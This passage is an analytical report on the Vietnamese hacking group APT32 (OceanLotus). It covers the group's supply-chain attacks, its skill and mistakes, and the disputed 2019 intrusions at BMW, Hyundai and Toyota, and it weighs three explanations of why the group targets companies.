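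The evidence that APT32 was responsible is weak. Kaspersky's software measured a 64% similarity between the program that installed the malware and one in an earlier report on the group, and its analysts found that both unpacked their contents in nearly the same way. The 64% figure measures shared code, not the probability that APT32 was responsible, and programmers often copy unpacking routines from one another. Kaspersky says only that the packages may be linked to the group, and WeLiveSecurity says ESET couldn't verify the attribution.

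The packages probably did little harm. Some secondary reports say they stayed online for ten months, but Kaspersky says PyPI removed them swiftly. Prajapati and Singh (2025) confirm Kaspersky's account in *Supply Chain Risk in Python*. They found two of the packages on 22 July and reported on 14 August that both were gone. The mistake may come from the ten-month gap between the uploads and Kaspersky's article.

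Kaspersky knew of no infections. Prajapati and Singh counted 90,692 messages in the hackers' chat, but that may not mean many victims, because malware that checks in automatically can produce that many from a few test machines. Still, Python is the main language of AI research, so a better-hidden package could reach an AI company's staff without the hackers sending any emails.

**The FireAnt updates.** The hijacked update server of FireAnt Metakit is a stronger case, because it delivered the SPECTRALVIPER malware itself. WeLiveSecurity found that Metakit didn't check updates for a valid digital signature, which shows who made a file, so it installed whatever the server offered.

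The hackers improved their malicious update in about two weeks. The first version, on 2 October 2025, had undisguised code and fetched an old copy of the SPECTRALVIPER backdoor from servers the group had used before. Another version, which appeared on 17 October, had heavily disguised code and used fresh copies of the backdoor and new servers. It sent the hackers a description of the computer and requested the next file, which would let them choose which computers received the backdoor.

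ESET saw only a few investors exposed to the malicious updates, and only a small subset of them received the backdoor. The real number is probably higher, but the pattern suggests that the hackers wanted particular people. ESET suspects a connection with Vietnamese investigations into financial crime. It tried several times to warn FireAnt but got no answer.

A group that can reach thousands of computers but infects only a handful may stay hidden for longer, because each infection is another chance for someone to notice. A small number of known victims in a supply-chain attack is therefore no reassurance to a company, since the hackers may have picked those few on purpose.

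**China's home-grown computers.** Under a programme known as Xinchuang, the Chinese government has been replacing foreign hardware and software in its offices with domestic products, partly to make spying harder. QiAnXin first warned of APT32 attacks on these systems in 2022, and later reported what it calls the first known supply-chain attack on them. English-language summaries of the news had appeared by December 2025, including HealSecurity's *OceanLotus Hacker Group Targeting Xinchuang IT Ecosystems to Launch Supply Chain Attacks*.

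The hackers entered an internal network by spear phishing, then tried to guess the password of the server that manages security software on the organisation's computers. That failed, but nearly a month later they got into the server, and QiAnXin suspects they used a zero-day. They then used it to send malicious updates to both Xinchuang and Windows machines. This resembles the FireAnt attack, except that the trusted server was inside the victim's network.

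Many Xinchuang computers run Linux-based systems, and most of the other methods would work against any Linux desktop. In one campaign the hackers used an e-book reader flaw that had been public since January 2024. But they also altered their malware so that Xinchuang systems would run it and ordinary Linux systems would reject it, and to do this they must have studied the Chinese software closely.

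They have been less successful at finding the right people. QiAnXin says APT32 can't tell which officials have switched to the new computers, so it sends phishing emails in bulk. Most of these victims are public bodies, not companies, but the attacks show that the group will learn an unfamiliar system to get information it wants.

### How skilled is APT32?

APT32 is a capable and very persistent group that mostly uses common techniques. Its greatest strength is probably its ability to recover. In Cobalt Kitty, it replaced its tools in two days, which is more impressive than any of the tools themselves. Huntress suspects that it spent four years on one activist's computer, which would show the same patience. To work this way, someone has to pay staff to maintain servers and rewrite malware for victims who may yield nothing for months.

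APT32 writes its own software. Cybereason counted six previously undocumented custom tools, and the Outlook backdoor was original enough to surprise experienced analysts. SPECTRALVIPER and the malware for Xinchuang systems also required competent programmers with time to spare. But much of this work skilfully combines known ideas, such as side-loading and DNS tunnelling, which many groups use.

APT32 borrows or buys much of its toolkit. In Cobalt Kitty, the group adapted several tools from public code on GitHub, and Elastic Security Labs found that POWERSEAL, a program the hackers used alongside SPECTRALVIPER, drew heavily on open-source projects. When APT32 got into Chinese border routers, it installed a backdoor that anyone can download.

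Cybereason noticed that the hackers worked hard to restore their Cobalt Strike setup even after the company had blocked it, and suggested that they preferred expendable tools and kept their own in reserve. That preference makes sense and isn't a sign of weakness. A custom backdoor loses much of its value once a security firm publishes a description of it, whereas Cobalt Strike is easy to replace and doesn't identify the user.

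#### Zero-days

The evidence that APT32 has used zero-days comes almost entirely from one firm, QiAnXin. In a January 2025 report, it says hackers it calls the "new OceanLotus" used several in 2023 to spy on China's military, energy and aerospace sectors. It adds that the older OceanLotus group inherited their resources and launched two more waves of zero-day attacks in March 2024. The flaws were in terminal-management software, which administrators use to send updates to every computer in an organisation. An intruder who controls it can see the whole staff list and choose whom to infect.

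QiAnXin doesn't identify the flaws, so outsiders can't check them, and it sells its own security software. The 2025 case is an inference from a failed attempt followed by a successful one, which a stolen password could explain equally well.

In its account of the 2023 attacks, QiAnXin says that the old and new groups share resources but use completely different methods. It also suggests that the new group collected more than a small Southeast Asian country could process, including material on Chinese projects in Africa and Central Asia, and hints that a larger power outside the region was involved. QiAnXin is a Chinese firm with political reasons to favor that idea, and its evidence is little more than the choice of targets and the timing of a cybersecurity agreement. If the idea were right, someone else would be at least partly responsible for the most impressive year in APT32's record.

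APT32 has probably used zero-days, and the best evidence is the attacks of March 2024. It is unknown whether the group found the flaws or bought them. They were in specialised Chinese products, which fewer researchers examine than products such as the iPhone or the Chrome browser, so they may have been much easier to find. These accounts include no case of APT32 breaking into a fully updated phone or browser with a flaw of its own.

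APT32 evidently reserves such flaws for select operations, and a convincing email is still enough for most targets. QiAnXin describes a high-level supply-chain attack in the first half of 2025, followed in early July by what it calls low-level phishing emails from the same group. The Chinese firm Antiy found more phishing from late 2025 into 2026, aimed at people in defence, diplomacy and think tanks. These attacks tricked users into opening disguised files and needed no software flaw, according to Antiy's *Analysis of OceanLotus Organization's Targeted Phishing Attacks Against Key Targets in China*. Antipov (2026), in *Уроки маскировки от APT32*, reported another multi-stage operation hidden behind harmless-looking files that July.

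#### Mistakes

The group can also be careless. In 2022 and 2023, its version of Cobalt Strike automatically took a screenshot of each infected computer. According to QiAnXin, some screenshots showed a hacker double-clicking the malware while controlling the computer remotely. The firm also placed the attackers of March 2024 in the UTC+7 time zone and pointed to 18 April, which that year was Hung Kings' Day, a public holiday in Vietnam.

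ESET found samples of SPECTRALVIPER in which the programmers had mistakenly left the internal names of its components, and used those names to reconstruct part of the design. The group also reused old servers and an old backdoor in the first FireAnt update, which made that attack easier to connect with earlier ones. Antiy recognised the phishing of 2025 and 2026 as the group's work because it involved a remote-control program the group had long used.

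QiAnXin found that the malware used in attacks in October and November 2025 checked whether the computer was running the firm's TianQing security software and shut itself down if so. This may suggest that the attackers could not get past TianQing, but QiAnXin is pleased with the finding and may be overstating what it means. Shutting down also helps keep new malware away from the people who would study it.

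Nearly everything known about APT32's methods comes from intrusions that were detected, often late and sometimes because the group made a mistake. Operations without mistakes are missing from the record, so the group's typical work may be more skilled than these cases suggest. It could also be less skilled, because security firms prefer to write about clever attacks and rarely publish long reports on crude emails that nobody opened.

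## The break-ins at BMW, Hyundai and Toyota

The usual example of APT32's economic espionage is its reported targeting of BMW, Hyundai and Toyota in 2019, the year that Vietnam's first wholly domestic carmaker, VinFast, began production. Most of the many articles concluding that the hackers were stealing car technology for VinFast repeat one German news report and a few short company statements, so they add little evidence of their own.

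### BMW

Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, broke the BMW story in early December 2019. According to the German trade paper Automobilwoche, the broadcaster reported that hackers had entered BMW's network that spring. They had set up a fake website made to look like that of BMW's branch in Thailand, used it to get malware onto a BMW computer, and spread from there. ZDNet's *BMW and Hyundai hacked by Vietnamese hackers, report claims* adds that they first entered a branch's network, and that they installed Cobalt Strike, the commercial testing kit.

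BMW's security staff noticed the hackers but watched them for months before taking the infected computers offline at the end of November. By watching, BMW could learn which machines the hackers controlled and how they moved between them. Removing the one backdoor it had found would have alerted the hackers, who might have had others, and APT32 had shown in Cobalt Kitty that it could replace its tools within two days. The risk of waiting was that the hackers would take something valuable or use a way in that nobody was watching.

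Automobilwoche reports that the hackers got no important data and failed to break into systems at BMW's headquarters. *BMW, Hyundai Targeted by Vietnamese Cyberspies* (Kovacs) reports no evidence that they reached the main data centre in Munich. But *Reputed Vietnamese APT group hacks BMW, Hyundai* (Barth) says the reassurance about sensitive data came from an IT security expert whom the broadcaster didn't name. BMW declined to discuss the case and said only, in general terms, that it had measures to keep intruders out and to detect and recover from incidents. So BMW did not publicly say that it had lost nothing serious, although people often credit it with saying so.

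The expert is probably right that the hackers never reached headquarters, since a company that watches intruders for months should know which servers they entered. It is harder to be sure that nothing sensitive left the network. Barth writes that BMW caught the intrusion early, but the hackers could have copied some files even in a short time before they were detected.

The Council on Foreign Relations has described the case in two ways. Its December 2019 tracker entry, *Targeting of BMW and Hyundai*, calls it an attempt to steal trade secrets. By October 2020, in its entry on the wider German cases, it wrote that the hackers were "suspected of stealing sensitive data from BMW". New information may have emerged in between, but the later description is two sentences long and doesn't identify the data, so it isn't a good reason to overrule the earlier account.

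BMW watched the hackers for months, so it may also have the best evidence of what they wanted, such as the folders they opened and the words they searched for. If BMW kept such records, it has not shared them with the reporters who covered the case.

### Hyundai

Very little is public about the Hyundai case, and the hackers may never have got in. ZDNet says they breached the company but notes that the German reporters gave no details. Automobilwoche and Kovacs say only that the hackers targeted it.

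A translation problem may explain the difference. Security Affairs' *Vietnam-linked Ocean Lotus hacked BMW and Hyundai networks* quotes the broadcaster as reporting that the hackers "had it apart" on Hyundai, which looks like a literal translation of a German idiom for being after something. If so, the original report may have claimed only that the hackers were after Hyundai, and the English headlines misreported this as a break-in.

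The only concrete detail is a fake website that imitated Hyundai's. *Vietnam-linked Hacking Group Targets Toyota, Other Companies* (Sebenius, 2019) also cites a researcher, who asked for anonymity, as saying that APT32 had created fake Hyundai and Toyota domains to try to get into the companies' networks. Hyundai would not tell Sebenius whether the group had targeted it, but said that it "promptly detects and responds" to security events. The hackers probably tried to break in, but there is no public evidence that they took anything.

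### Toyota

Toyota disclosed more than BMW or Hyundai, announcing several incidents in four countries. On 21 February 2019 Toyota Australia said that it had suffered a cyberattack. The attack disrupted its phones, email and parts deliveries, but the company said that no customer or employee data had been compromised. On 19 March Toyota detected unauthorised access at its subsidiaries in Thailand and Vietnam, according to SecurityWeek's *Millions of Toyota Customers in Japan Hit by Data Breach*. The largest incident happened two days later, at its dealers in Tokyo.

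In a customer notice of 1 April, *東京地区販売店における顧客情報流出の可能性に関するお知らせ* (2019), the dealer Toyota Mobility Tokyo listed eight companies whose network the intruders had entered. Five belonged to the former Toyota Tokyo Sales Holdings group, and the other three included two Lexus dealers. Up to 3.1 million items of customer information on a server connected to that network might have leaked. The company had not confirmed a leak, and said the data included no credit card information. SecurityWeek lists names, addresses, dates of birth and occupations among the exposed data.

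The 3.1 million in the notice is the number of items of information, but many news reports gave it as the number of customers. One customer could account for several items. The hackers had reached a server that held the data, and Toyota could not rule out that they had copied it. Barth's later article calls this a "compromise" of 3.1 million items, which makes the loss sound more certain than it was. Toyota Mobility Tokyo promised to keep investigating, but there seems to have been no final public finding.

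Toyota's Vietnamese subsidiary issued an even vaguer statement, quoted in Naked Security's *Possible Toyota data breach affecting 3.1 million customers*. The subsidiary said it might have been the target of an attack and that some customer data "may have been potentially accessed".

When Toyota announced the Tokyo breach, it had not commented on whether APT32 was responsible, according to Lyngaas's *Toyota data breach affects up to 3.1 million customers*. In December, a Toyota official who asked not to be named told Sebenius that APT32 was responsible. Brian Lyons, a Toyota spokesman, confirmed only that the company had discovered in March that someone had targeted it in Vietnam and Thailand and through the Tokyo subsidiary.

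The official's claim deserves some weight, because Toyota's staff could see the results of its internal investigation and the company had little to gain by accusing the government of a country where it does business. But Sebenius reports no technical evidence from the official, who may have been repeating the view of a security firm Toyota had hired.

The evidence against APT32 is weaker for the attack on Toyota Australia. Lyons's list does not include it, and the link comes from outside experts who suggested that the group was the likely culprit. The attack also knocked out the company's phones and email, which is strange for a group that wants to stay hidden. Toyota Australia may have shut down some systems itself to contain the intruders, or the attackers may have been someone else.

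### The argument that this was theft of car technology

While the campaign was under way, FireEye judged with moderate confidence that it supported the Vietnamese government's stated goals for making vehicles and parts. Nick Carr, a senior manager at the firm, said in CyberScoop's *Vietnam’s premier hacking group ramps up targeting of global car companies* that APT32 had sent malicious lures to between five and ten organisations in the car industry since February. He would not say whether any had worked. Tom Bonner of BlackBerry Cylance, another security firm, had also seen a recent increase in the group's targeting of carmakers.

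The number of targets is the most persuasive part of the argument. A single carmaker might have interested the Vietnamese authorities because of a tax dispute or an important customer. An interest in the car industry itself more simply explains approaches to at least five organisations within weeks. Carr said that APT32 didn't often target a whole industry.

The timing also roughly fits. VinFast planned to start pilot production in March 2019 and full production in September, and its parent company, the conglomerate Vingroup, opened the factory in June. A new carmaker has much to learn from established ones, and Vietnam's government had said it wanted a domestic car industry.

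The hackers continued to use lookalike domains, web addresses chosen to resemble those of real companies, through the year. In December, John Hultquist, FireEye's director of intelligence analysis, told Sebenius that the firm had recently seen more such domains imitating car companies and suspected that APT32 had registered them. The domains help identify the hackers' intended targets but don't establish their motive.

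In the summer of 2019, the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) emailed its members a warning from Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, about possible cyberattacks on German carmakers. According to Security Affairs, a spokeswoman for the agency later said that APT32 had become important and deserved attention, particularly because it was targeting the car industry.

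This warning is the closest thing to an official finding in the three cases. The agency evidently took the threat to carmakers seriously and was willing to name the group. But in her published remark, the spokeswoman didn't name a sponsor or explain what the hackers wanted. The warning also may not be independent of the BMW case, because BMW was probably already watching the hackers by then and could have told the agency about them.

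Several experts went further than FireEye. ZDNet reports that experts believed Vietnam was using stolen technology to help VinFast, much as China had used it to build up its aircraft industry. CrowdStrike told Sebenius that APT32 had stolen intellectual property, but the article doesn't link that claim to a particular carmaker or design. Other experts told Sebenius that the group wanted an advantage in negotiations, or wanted to check that foreign companies were obeying Vietnamese rules.

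### What VinFast had already bought

VinFast had less need to steal BMW technology than these accounts imply, because more than a year before the break-in it had openly arranged to buy some. On 18 January 2018 it signed a $5 million contract with the Italian design firm Pininfarina and announced plans to buy intellectual property rights from BMW, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vinfast spends $5 million on Italian car designs* (2018). *VinFast to showcase models at Paris Motor Show* (2018), an announcement on the website of VinFast's parent company, Vingroup, states that VinFast had already acquired the rights. Duc Huy's *VinFast buys BMW's copyright to produce cars* (2018) calls the deal a framework contract, under which VinFast would use some parts that BMW had developed.

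These descriptions are compatible if the companies had agreed on general terms and left the details for later. The price and full terms of the BMW deal do not appear to be public, but the cars show roughly what VinFast got. Autocar's *Vinfast launches Lux A2.0 saloon and Lux AS2.0 SUV* describes the two models at the Paris motor show in October 2018. VinFast built them on the platforms (basic structures) of the outgoing BMW 5 Series and X5, with two-litre petrol engines derived from BMW's N20. Its engineers modified the platforms to improve pedestrian and side-impact protection.

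VinFast had sources of expertise besides BMW. It had a licence to make a small car that General Motors had sold in Britain as the Vauxhall Viva, and in 2018 General Motors agreed to transfer its Vietnamese operation to VinFast. VinFast had also hired a former General Motors designer and experienced engineers from several countries, and was using Bosch, Magna and Siemens as contractors.

VinFast did not license Valvetronic, BMW's system for varying how far an engine's intake valves open. But it probably had little need to steal the system, because it had already commissioned a more conventional replacement by October 2018, months before the hackers entered BMW.

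The dates weaken the theory more generally. VinFast had accepted the final designs for its first two cars by the end of 2017. A company is unlikely to redesign a car between pilot production in March and full production in September, so files stolen from BMW in 2019 would have come too late for these models. They could still have helped VinFast fix production problems or design later cars.

The licence doesn't rule out theft. It covered platforms that BMW was about to replace, so VinFast still had reason to want the newer ones, and engineers who knew the old platforms would have found stolen plans easier to use. But VinFast depended on BMW's technology for both of its main models and would have risked that relationship if caught with stolen files. Vietnamese officials could have ordered the hacking without telling VinFast, but someone would eventually have had to explain to its engineers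 where the drawings came from.

The theory is more plausible if the hackers were looking for electric car technology. VinFast was already planning an electric car in 2018, and it switched entirely from petrol to electric cars in 2022, according to Edison Group's *VinFast Auto*. Stolen plans for a petrol engine would have lost most of their value to the company within about three years, whereas battery or electric motor designs could have remained useful. But the published accounts of the break-ins don't mention that the hackers searched for electric car technology.

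### Customer records and sales offices

The Toyota data doesn't fit well with the theory that the hackers wanted car technology. A list of Tokyo car owners, with their addresses and occupations, wouldn't help anyone design a car. It could help someone find or impersonate a person on the list, which would be more useful to a security service than to a manufacturer. The hackers might also have been using the dealers to reach Toyota's wider network, in which case the customer data just happened to be on the first server that the company had to disclose.

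Public disclosures tend to overrepresent customer data. A company that may have lost personal information has to answer to its customers, but it has good reason to keep quiet about a stolen drawing. Toyota's statements therefore show that customer data was at risk, but not that the hackers were after it.

The hackers may have wanted commercial information rather than technology. In the known cases they targeted local branches, subsidiaries and dealers, which are more likely to hold prices, dealers' margins and launch plans than engine designs. Such information from Thailand and Vietnam would have been valuable to a new Vietnamese competitor, and passing it to VinFast would also have been economic espionage. This explanation fits the Thai and Vietnamese targets better than the technology theory, but it also doesn't explain why they targeted Tokyo, where VinFast was not selling cars.

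None of the accounts of the 2019 campaign traces a stolen file to VinFast or any other Vietnamese company. The BMW licence would make such a link unusually hard to find, because a BMW feature in a VinFast car would normally have an innocent explanation. VinFast's later success is also weak evidence of theft. Edison Group puts the company's share of the Vietnamese car market at around 40%, but a company with licensed designs, experienced foreign engineers and a wealthy parent could have achieved that without stolen files.

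FireEye's moderate confidence that the campaign was meant to help Vietnam's car industry seems about right, but that is a judgement about motive. The evidence that the hackers obtained any car technology is much weaker:

| Company | What was entered | What was taken | Who says so | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | A branch's network and other computers, but reportedly not headquarters | Reportedly nothing sensitive | Bayerischer Rundfunk, partly citing an unnamed expert; the Council on Foreign Relations later reported suspected theft | High for the break-in; moderate for APT32 and for the lack of serious loss |
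| Hyundai | Unclear; the hackers imitated its website | Nothing known | Bayerischer Rundfunk; an unnamed researcher, to Sebenius | Moderate for an attempt by APT32; low for a break-in |
| Toyota, Tokyo dealers | A network with a server holding up to 3.1 million items of customer information | No confirmed theft | Toyota Mobility Tokyo; an unnamed Toyota official on APT32 | Very high for the break-in; moderate for APT32; unknown for theft |
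| Toyota, Thailand and Vietnam | Unspecified systems | Possibly customer data in Vietnam | Toyota and its subsidiaries; the same official on APT32 | Fairly high for a break-in; moderate for APT32; unknown for theft |
| Toyota Australia | Unspecified systems; phones and email disrupted | No customer or employee data, according to the company | Toyota Australia; outside experts on APT32 | High for the attack; low for APT32 |

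## Why Vietnam's hackers enter companies

In 2019 the experts watching APT32 most closely disagreed about what it wanted from companies, and researchers have since offered three main explanations. The first is that the group steals technology to help Vietnamese industry catch up and compete. The second is that the government wants leverage over foreign investors who have to deal with it. The third is that the state uses hackers to watch and police people and businesses at home.

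Of these explanations, only technological catch-up clearly fits the definition of economic espionage. The explanations also imply different victims. A group that wants technology could break into any company with useful designs, wherever the company operates, but a government seeking leverage has little reason to hack a company that has no business in Vietnam.

### Industrial catch-up

Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's vice president of intelligence, gave Sebenius the best-known version of this explanation. He said Vietnam was at an earlier stage of development than China and had turned to hacking to become more competitive, as China once did. He called it "kind of like a mini-China story". CrowdStrike said Vietnam's economic espionage began in 2012 and rose sharply in 2018. Eric Rosenbach, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also thought Vietnam's hackers had probably noticed how well China's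 had done.

The carmakers are the best evidence for catch-up, because the group approached at least five organisations in an industry that Vietnam wanted to build. Catch-up could also explain the targeting of consumer goods companies. Andrew Grotto, who worked on cybersecurity at the White House until 2017, told Sebenius that Vietnam had for years targeted American businesses relevant to its economy, including makers of consumer products. CyberScoop's *This hacking group with suspected ties to the Vietnamese government* lists trade secrets, logs of confidential conversations and scheduling plans among the material APT32 stole. But trade secrets can include price lists as well as designs, and a price list would be just as useful in a negotiation.

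Vietnam's desire to catch up with foreign competitors leaves many of the recorded intrusions unexplained. A hotel developer has few designs worth copying, and files from a Vietnamese bank or newspaper would do little to help Vietnam compete.

In 2017 Nick Carr, who led FireEye's work on the group, told CNBC that in several cases the hackers seemed to be checking whether companies followed Vietnamese regulations. He called this "a significant departure" from the large-scale theft of intellectual property by Chinese groups, in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Aligned With Vietnam Government Are Attacking Foreign Companies*. Yet two years later he gave FireEye's judgement that the attacks on carmakers supported Vietnam's manufacturing goals. Both judgements could be right if the group's motives varied from victim to victim or changed around 2018. The later judgement is also a little more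 credible because Carr was evidently not defending a fixed theory.

ESET's (2026) report on state-aligned hacking from April to September 2026 describes attacks on a range of Taiwanese semiconductor organisations, which the company considers consistent with China's long-running industrial espionage. By contrast, APT32's known interest in carmakers lasted about a year. VinFast's switch to electric cars gave Vietnam a new reason to want foreign battery technology, but no battery maker appears among the group's known later victims. This is only weak evidence against industrial catch-up as a motive, because few of the group's later victims are known.

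A record of what the hackers opened at several manufacturers could refute the theory that they came for technology. The theory would be hard to maintain if they had reached the engineering servers but copied only tax and sales files.

### Leverage over foreign investors

The best evidence for leverage is the list of victims that FireEye published in May 2017. FireEye listed nine intrusions by year, country and industry. Bloomberg and Asia Times reported further details, including a tenth victim, a consulting firm. FireEye didn't give a purpose for each intrusion, so the last column below is an inference from who the victims were.

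| Year | Victim | Known tie to Vietnam | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | German manufacturer | About to build a factory there | Leverage |
| 2014 | Network security firm | Vietnamese | Unclear; perhaps a way into its customers |
| 2015 and 2016 | Media (two intrusions) | Vietnamese | Domestic control |
| 2016 | Bank | Vietnamese | Domestic control |
| 2016 | Chinese hotel developer | Planned to expand there | Leverage |
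| 2016 | Philippine technology infrastructure company | None published | Unclear |
| 2016–17 | A US and a Philippine consumer goods company | Subsidiaries there | Leverage or catch-up |
| 2017 | British-based consulting firm | Offices there | Leverage |

The German manufacturer's designs would have been worth stealing even if it had no plans for a factory in Vietnam, so a technology thief had no reason to wait for those plans. But the Vietnamese government would soon have to deal with the company over the factory. Carr told Reuters, in an interview that Asia Times carried, that the timing was probably no coincidence and that the government had an "unfair advantage".

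Hamilton's *New Report Alleges Cyber Espionage is Aligned with Vietnamese State Interests* says Carr told TechCrunch that the intrusions seemed to coincide with many victims' dealings with the Vietnamese government on regulatory matters. If so, the timing is strong evidence for the leverage explanation, because the catch-up explanation gives no reason to expect it. But FireEye did not publish the dates of the intrusions or the dealings. To check the claim, an outsider would also need to know how many of FireEye's other clients had similar dealings without being hacked.

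The hackers' choice of staff fits too. They targeted executives and people in finance and human resources. Their bait documents included a report on salaries and allowances, a list of employees' violations, and details of a debt, none of which seems designed for an engineer. This evidence is limited, though, because human resources may just have been an easy way in, as the use of a CV as bait suggests.

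The hackers also took personnel records from several companies. Carr told the New York Times that these would be of very little use to anyone but the Vietnamese government, according to Democracy Digest's *Vietnam’s hackers targeting foreign firms with anti-dissident tactics*. This is slightly overstated, since a competitor could use a salary list to poach staff, but a government is the most likely to want personnel records from several unrelated companies.

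The consulting firm may have been valuable to the hackers because of its clients. FireEye believed the group was targeting consultancies that might have connections with foreign investors, according to Dark Reading (2017). Breaking into one such firm could reveal the plans of many companies, including some that had never opened an office in Vietnam.

Carr told Sebenius that in one case FireEye had seen APT32 collect information on a corporation doing business in Vietnam, then selectively leak it to sway public opinion about the company. He wouldn't name the company or give further details.

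This is better evidence of the hackers' purpose than most of the record because it concerns how they used the information. Leaking it would make little sense if they wanted to copy a product, but a government in a dispute with a foreign company could gain a lot by turning the public against the company. Without the company's name, outsiders can't tell whether there was a dispute or whether the leak worked. A Vietnamese competitor might also have gained from the scandal. If helping a competitor was the aim, the case would be economic espionage, even though no technology changed hands.

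Leverage doesn't explain the break-ins at Vietnamese media companies or the Tokyo car dealers, but it may explain those at carmakers. John Hultquist, also of FireEye, described the group's targets in that industry as foreign carmakers doing business in Vietnam, so the government may have wanted to know how they would respond to a tax or an import rule. A rule affecting the whole industry could explain why the hackers approached several companies within weeks, but no such rule appears in the published accounts.

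SecurityWeek wrote in 2017 that all the corporate intrusions would give Vietnam's government either an advantage in discussions or a better understanding of foreign companies. The second half of that claim is too broad, because almost any stolen file improves someone's understanding of the company it came from. A testable version would be that APT32 chooses foreign companies because they have business pending with the Vietnamese state. Several foreign victims with no business or plans in Vietnam would count strongly against this, as would a complete set of intrusion dates that didn't cluster around negotiations or inspections.

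### Domestic control

APT32 has spied on Vietnamese critics of the government for as long as researchers have tracked it. According to Thayer, it ran fake activist and anti-corruption news sites for several years to track and attack their visitors. Researchers had paid less attention to its interest in Vietnamese companies until ESET's June 2026 study made it much more prominent.

#### The construction company

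The main corporate victim in the study is the Vietnamese infrastructure and transport builder, which ESET doesn't name. The hackers stayed in its network for well over a year, until early 2026. WeLiveSecurity gives two start dates, mid-2024 and November 2024, which may reflect different evidence. In one of the article's lists, three of the four command servers used against the company first appear in July 2024, though another list gives later dates for two of them. The hackers may therefore have been preparing for months before ESET could place them on the network.

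The hackers side-loaded their SPECTRALVIPER backdoor through a genuine program, and renamed one copy of that program to look like AutoCAD, the drafting software engineers use. An administrator glancing through the programs on a builder's computers would expect to see AutoCAD.

ESET infers the hackers' purpose mainly from Vietnamese politics, and doesn't say which departments they reached or which files they copied. Since 2016, the Communist Party's anti-corruption campaign, known as Blazing Furnace, has put party officials and businessmen on trial. Two presidents have resigned over corruption scandals since 2023, and the party reportedly disciplined 9,600 members in 2025. ESET thinks that Vietnam's security services are putting more resources into such cases, and that APT32 "could be somehow associated with these efforts".

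ESET has better evidence that the hacking served a corruption or financial-crime investigation in the case of the stock investors than in the case of the builder. In late October 2025 Vietnam's financial regulator revealed that about 70 major companies had misreported bond sales, and the country's main share index fell 5.5%. Investigators had presumably been at work for some time, and the hackers had begun sending investors malicious FireAnt updates at the start of that month. ESET concludes that the FireAnt attack was probably part of such an investigation. It doesn't draw the same conclusion about the builder. It says only that both targets echo recent court cases, and it doesn't identify a case involving the builder or its industry.

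The English press release, ESET's *Vietnam-aligned OceanLotus pivots to spy on domestic targets* (2026), is similarly cautious. pressetext's *Von der Dissidentenjagd zur Korruptionsbekämpfung?*, a release from ESET's German office, goes further. It says there are many signs that the group is now turning to fighting corruption at home, and that it seems to have stopped hunting dissidents in Germany and spying on BMW.

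#### Why hack a company the police could raid?

One objection to the anti-corruption explanation is that Vietnam's government shouldn't need to spend more than a year hiding in a Vietnamese company's network, because it could order the company to hand over its files or send the police to collect them.

Police might hack a company instead of raiding it because a raid warns everyone involved, who can then destroy records or leave the country. Secrecy is especially useful in corruption cases because the suspects may include officials who would hear about a formal investigation in advance. Vietnam would not be the only state to use hackers for police work. ESET thinks it likely that hackers aligned with China have supported Chinese law enforcement against fraud gangs in the region.

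But the intrusion could also have served other purposes. Infrastructure companies bid for public contracts, so a rival might want the builder's prices. One faction in the party might want damaging material on another. The builder may also have had foreign partners whose plans interested the government. Anti-corruption work is a reasonable guess, perhaps the best available, but ESET reports no evidence from inside the network that favours it over these alternatives.

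#### What domestic control covers

Domestic control explains the targeting of the Vietnamese media companies and the bank on FireEye's list, the stock investors and the builder. It probably also explains the targeting of the agribusiness and the financial company where Elastic Security Labs found SPECTRALVIPER. It can apply to foreign companies in Vietnam too, since checking whether they follow the government's rules is a form of policing. In those cases, control is hard to separate from leverage. An official who learns that a foreign factory has underpaid its taxes can fine the company or save the information for the next negotiation.

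It doesn't explain the attacks on BMW, the Tokyo dealers or a German manufacturer that had not yet arrived in Vietnam. None of the three explanations accounts well for the attacks on Chinese security researchers and technology companies. Those attacks, like the emails to Chinese officials about the coronavirus, look more like ordinary spying on a powerful neighbour.

Evidence that the builder's stolen bids reached a competitor would refute the explanation for that case. The anti-corruption version would also become doubtful if there were no inspection, arrest or disciplinary case connected with the company in the next few years, although investigators sometimes watch a company and find nothing.

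#### Has the group turned inward?

ESET says APT32 has become more selective abroad and focused more on domestic targets since Facebook exposed CyberOne in 2020. It calls this a "potential" shift and says it is unclear whether it is temporary or long-term.

Even "shift" may be too strong a word. Four of the nine intrusions in FireEye's table were at Vietnamese organisations, so the group was spying on domestic businesses a decade before the builder. It also kept working abroad during the period ESET studied. ThreatBook described its attack on Chinese security researchers in late 2024, and QiAnXin and Antiy reported campaigns against Chinese targets in 2025 and 2026. ESET's list of SPECTRALVIPER servers includes one, first seen in October 2025, whose name refers to Filipino teams. The hackers choose server names to suit their victims, so this one may indicate a target in the Philippines, though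 the name alone is weak evidence.

A real shift by APT32 also wouldn't mean Vietnam was spying less abroad. SOCRadar believes WeaveLotus was collecting documents from Southeast Asian governments to support Vietnam's foreign policy and military intelligence, according to The Hacker News. If WeaveLotus works for the Vietnamese state, which remains unproven, the government may have given some of its foreign spying to another team.

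### What the security firms could see

The three explanations come from firms that saw different parts of the group's activity. FireEye, an American firm with large corporate clients, found attacks on multinationals. The Chinese firms QiAnXin, ThreatBook and Antiy found attacks on China. ESET found two campaigns inside Vietnam and concluded that the group was turning inward. Each firm may have described what it saw accurately, but none had a representative sample.

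Most of the foreign victims on FireEye's list had business interests in Vietnam, which is unsurprising because the investigation began with break-ins at several corporations that had such interests. FireEye then looked for the same hackers among its other clients, which reduces the selection bias but doesn't remove it, because a manufacturer with no Vietnamese business and no FireEye contract could still have gone unnoticed. CyberScoop reported at least 12 targeted private organisations, more than FireEye listed, so the public list is also incomplete.

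The sharp rise CrowdStrike reported from 2018 could partly be an effect of better detection. FireEye had published a description of the group's tools in May 2017, which may have helped analysts recognise more of its intrusions. Sebenius's article doesn't give the number of cases or say whether CrowdStrike had gained customers in the region. A real increase is still plausible, particularly given the attacks on carmakers, but its size is unknown.

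Companies' silence adds to the problem. Robert Trong Tran, who ran the cybersecurity business of the accounting firm PwC in Vietnam, told Reuters in 2017 that he knew of no European company that hackers had broken into there. FireEye described a German one soon afterward. If someone in Tran's job hadn't heard of such cases, most foreign investors probably hadn't either.

Vietnamese victims are probably even harder to count. A Vietnamese security firm would take a risk by publishing evidence against a group that people associate with its own government. Carr also told CyberScoop that it was difficult to get network monitoring equipment through Vietnamese customs. Both problems would hide domestic cases from the early record, so the group may always have spied on Vietnamese companies about as much as it does now.

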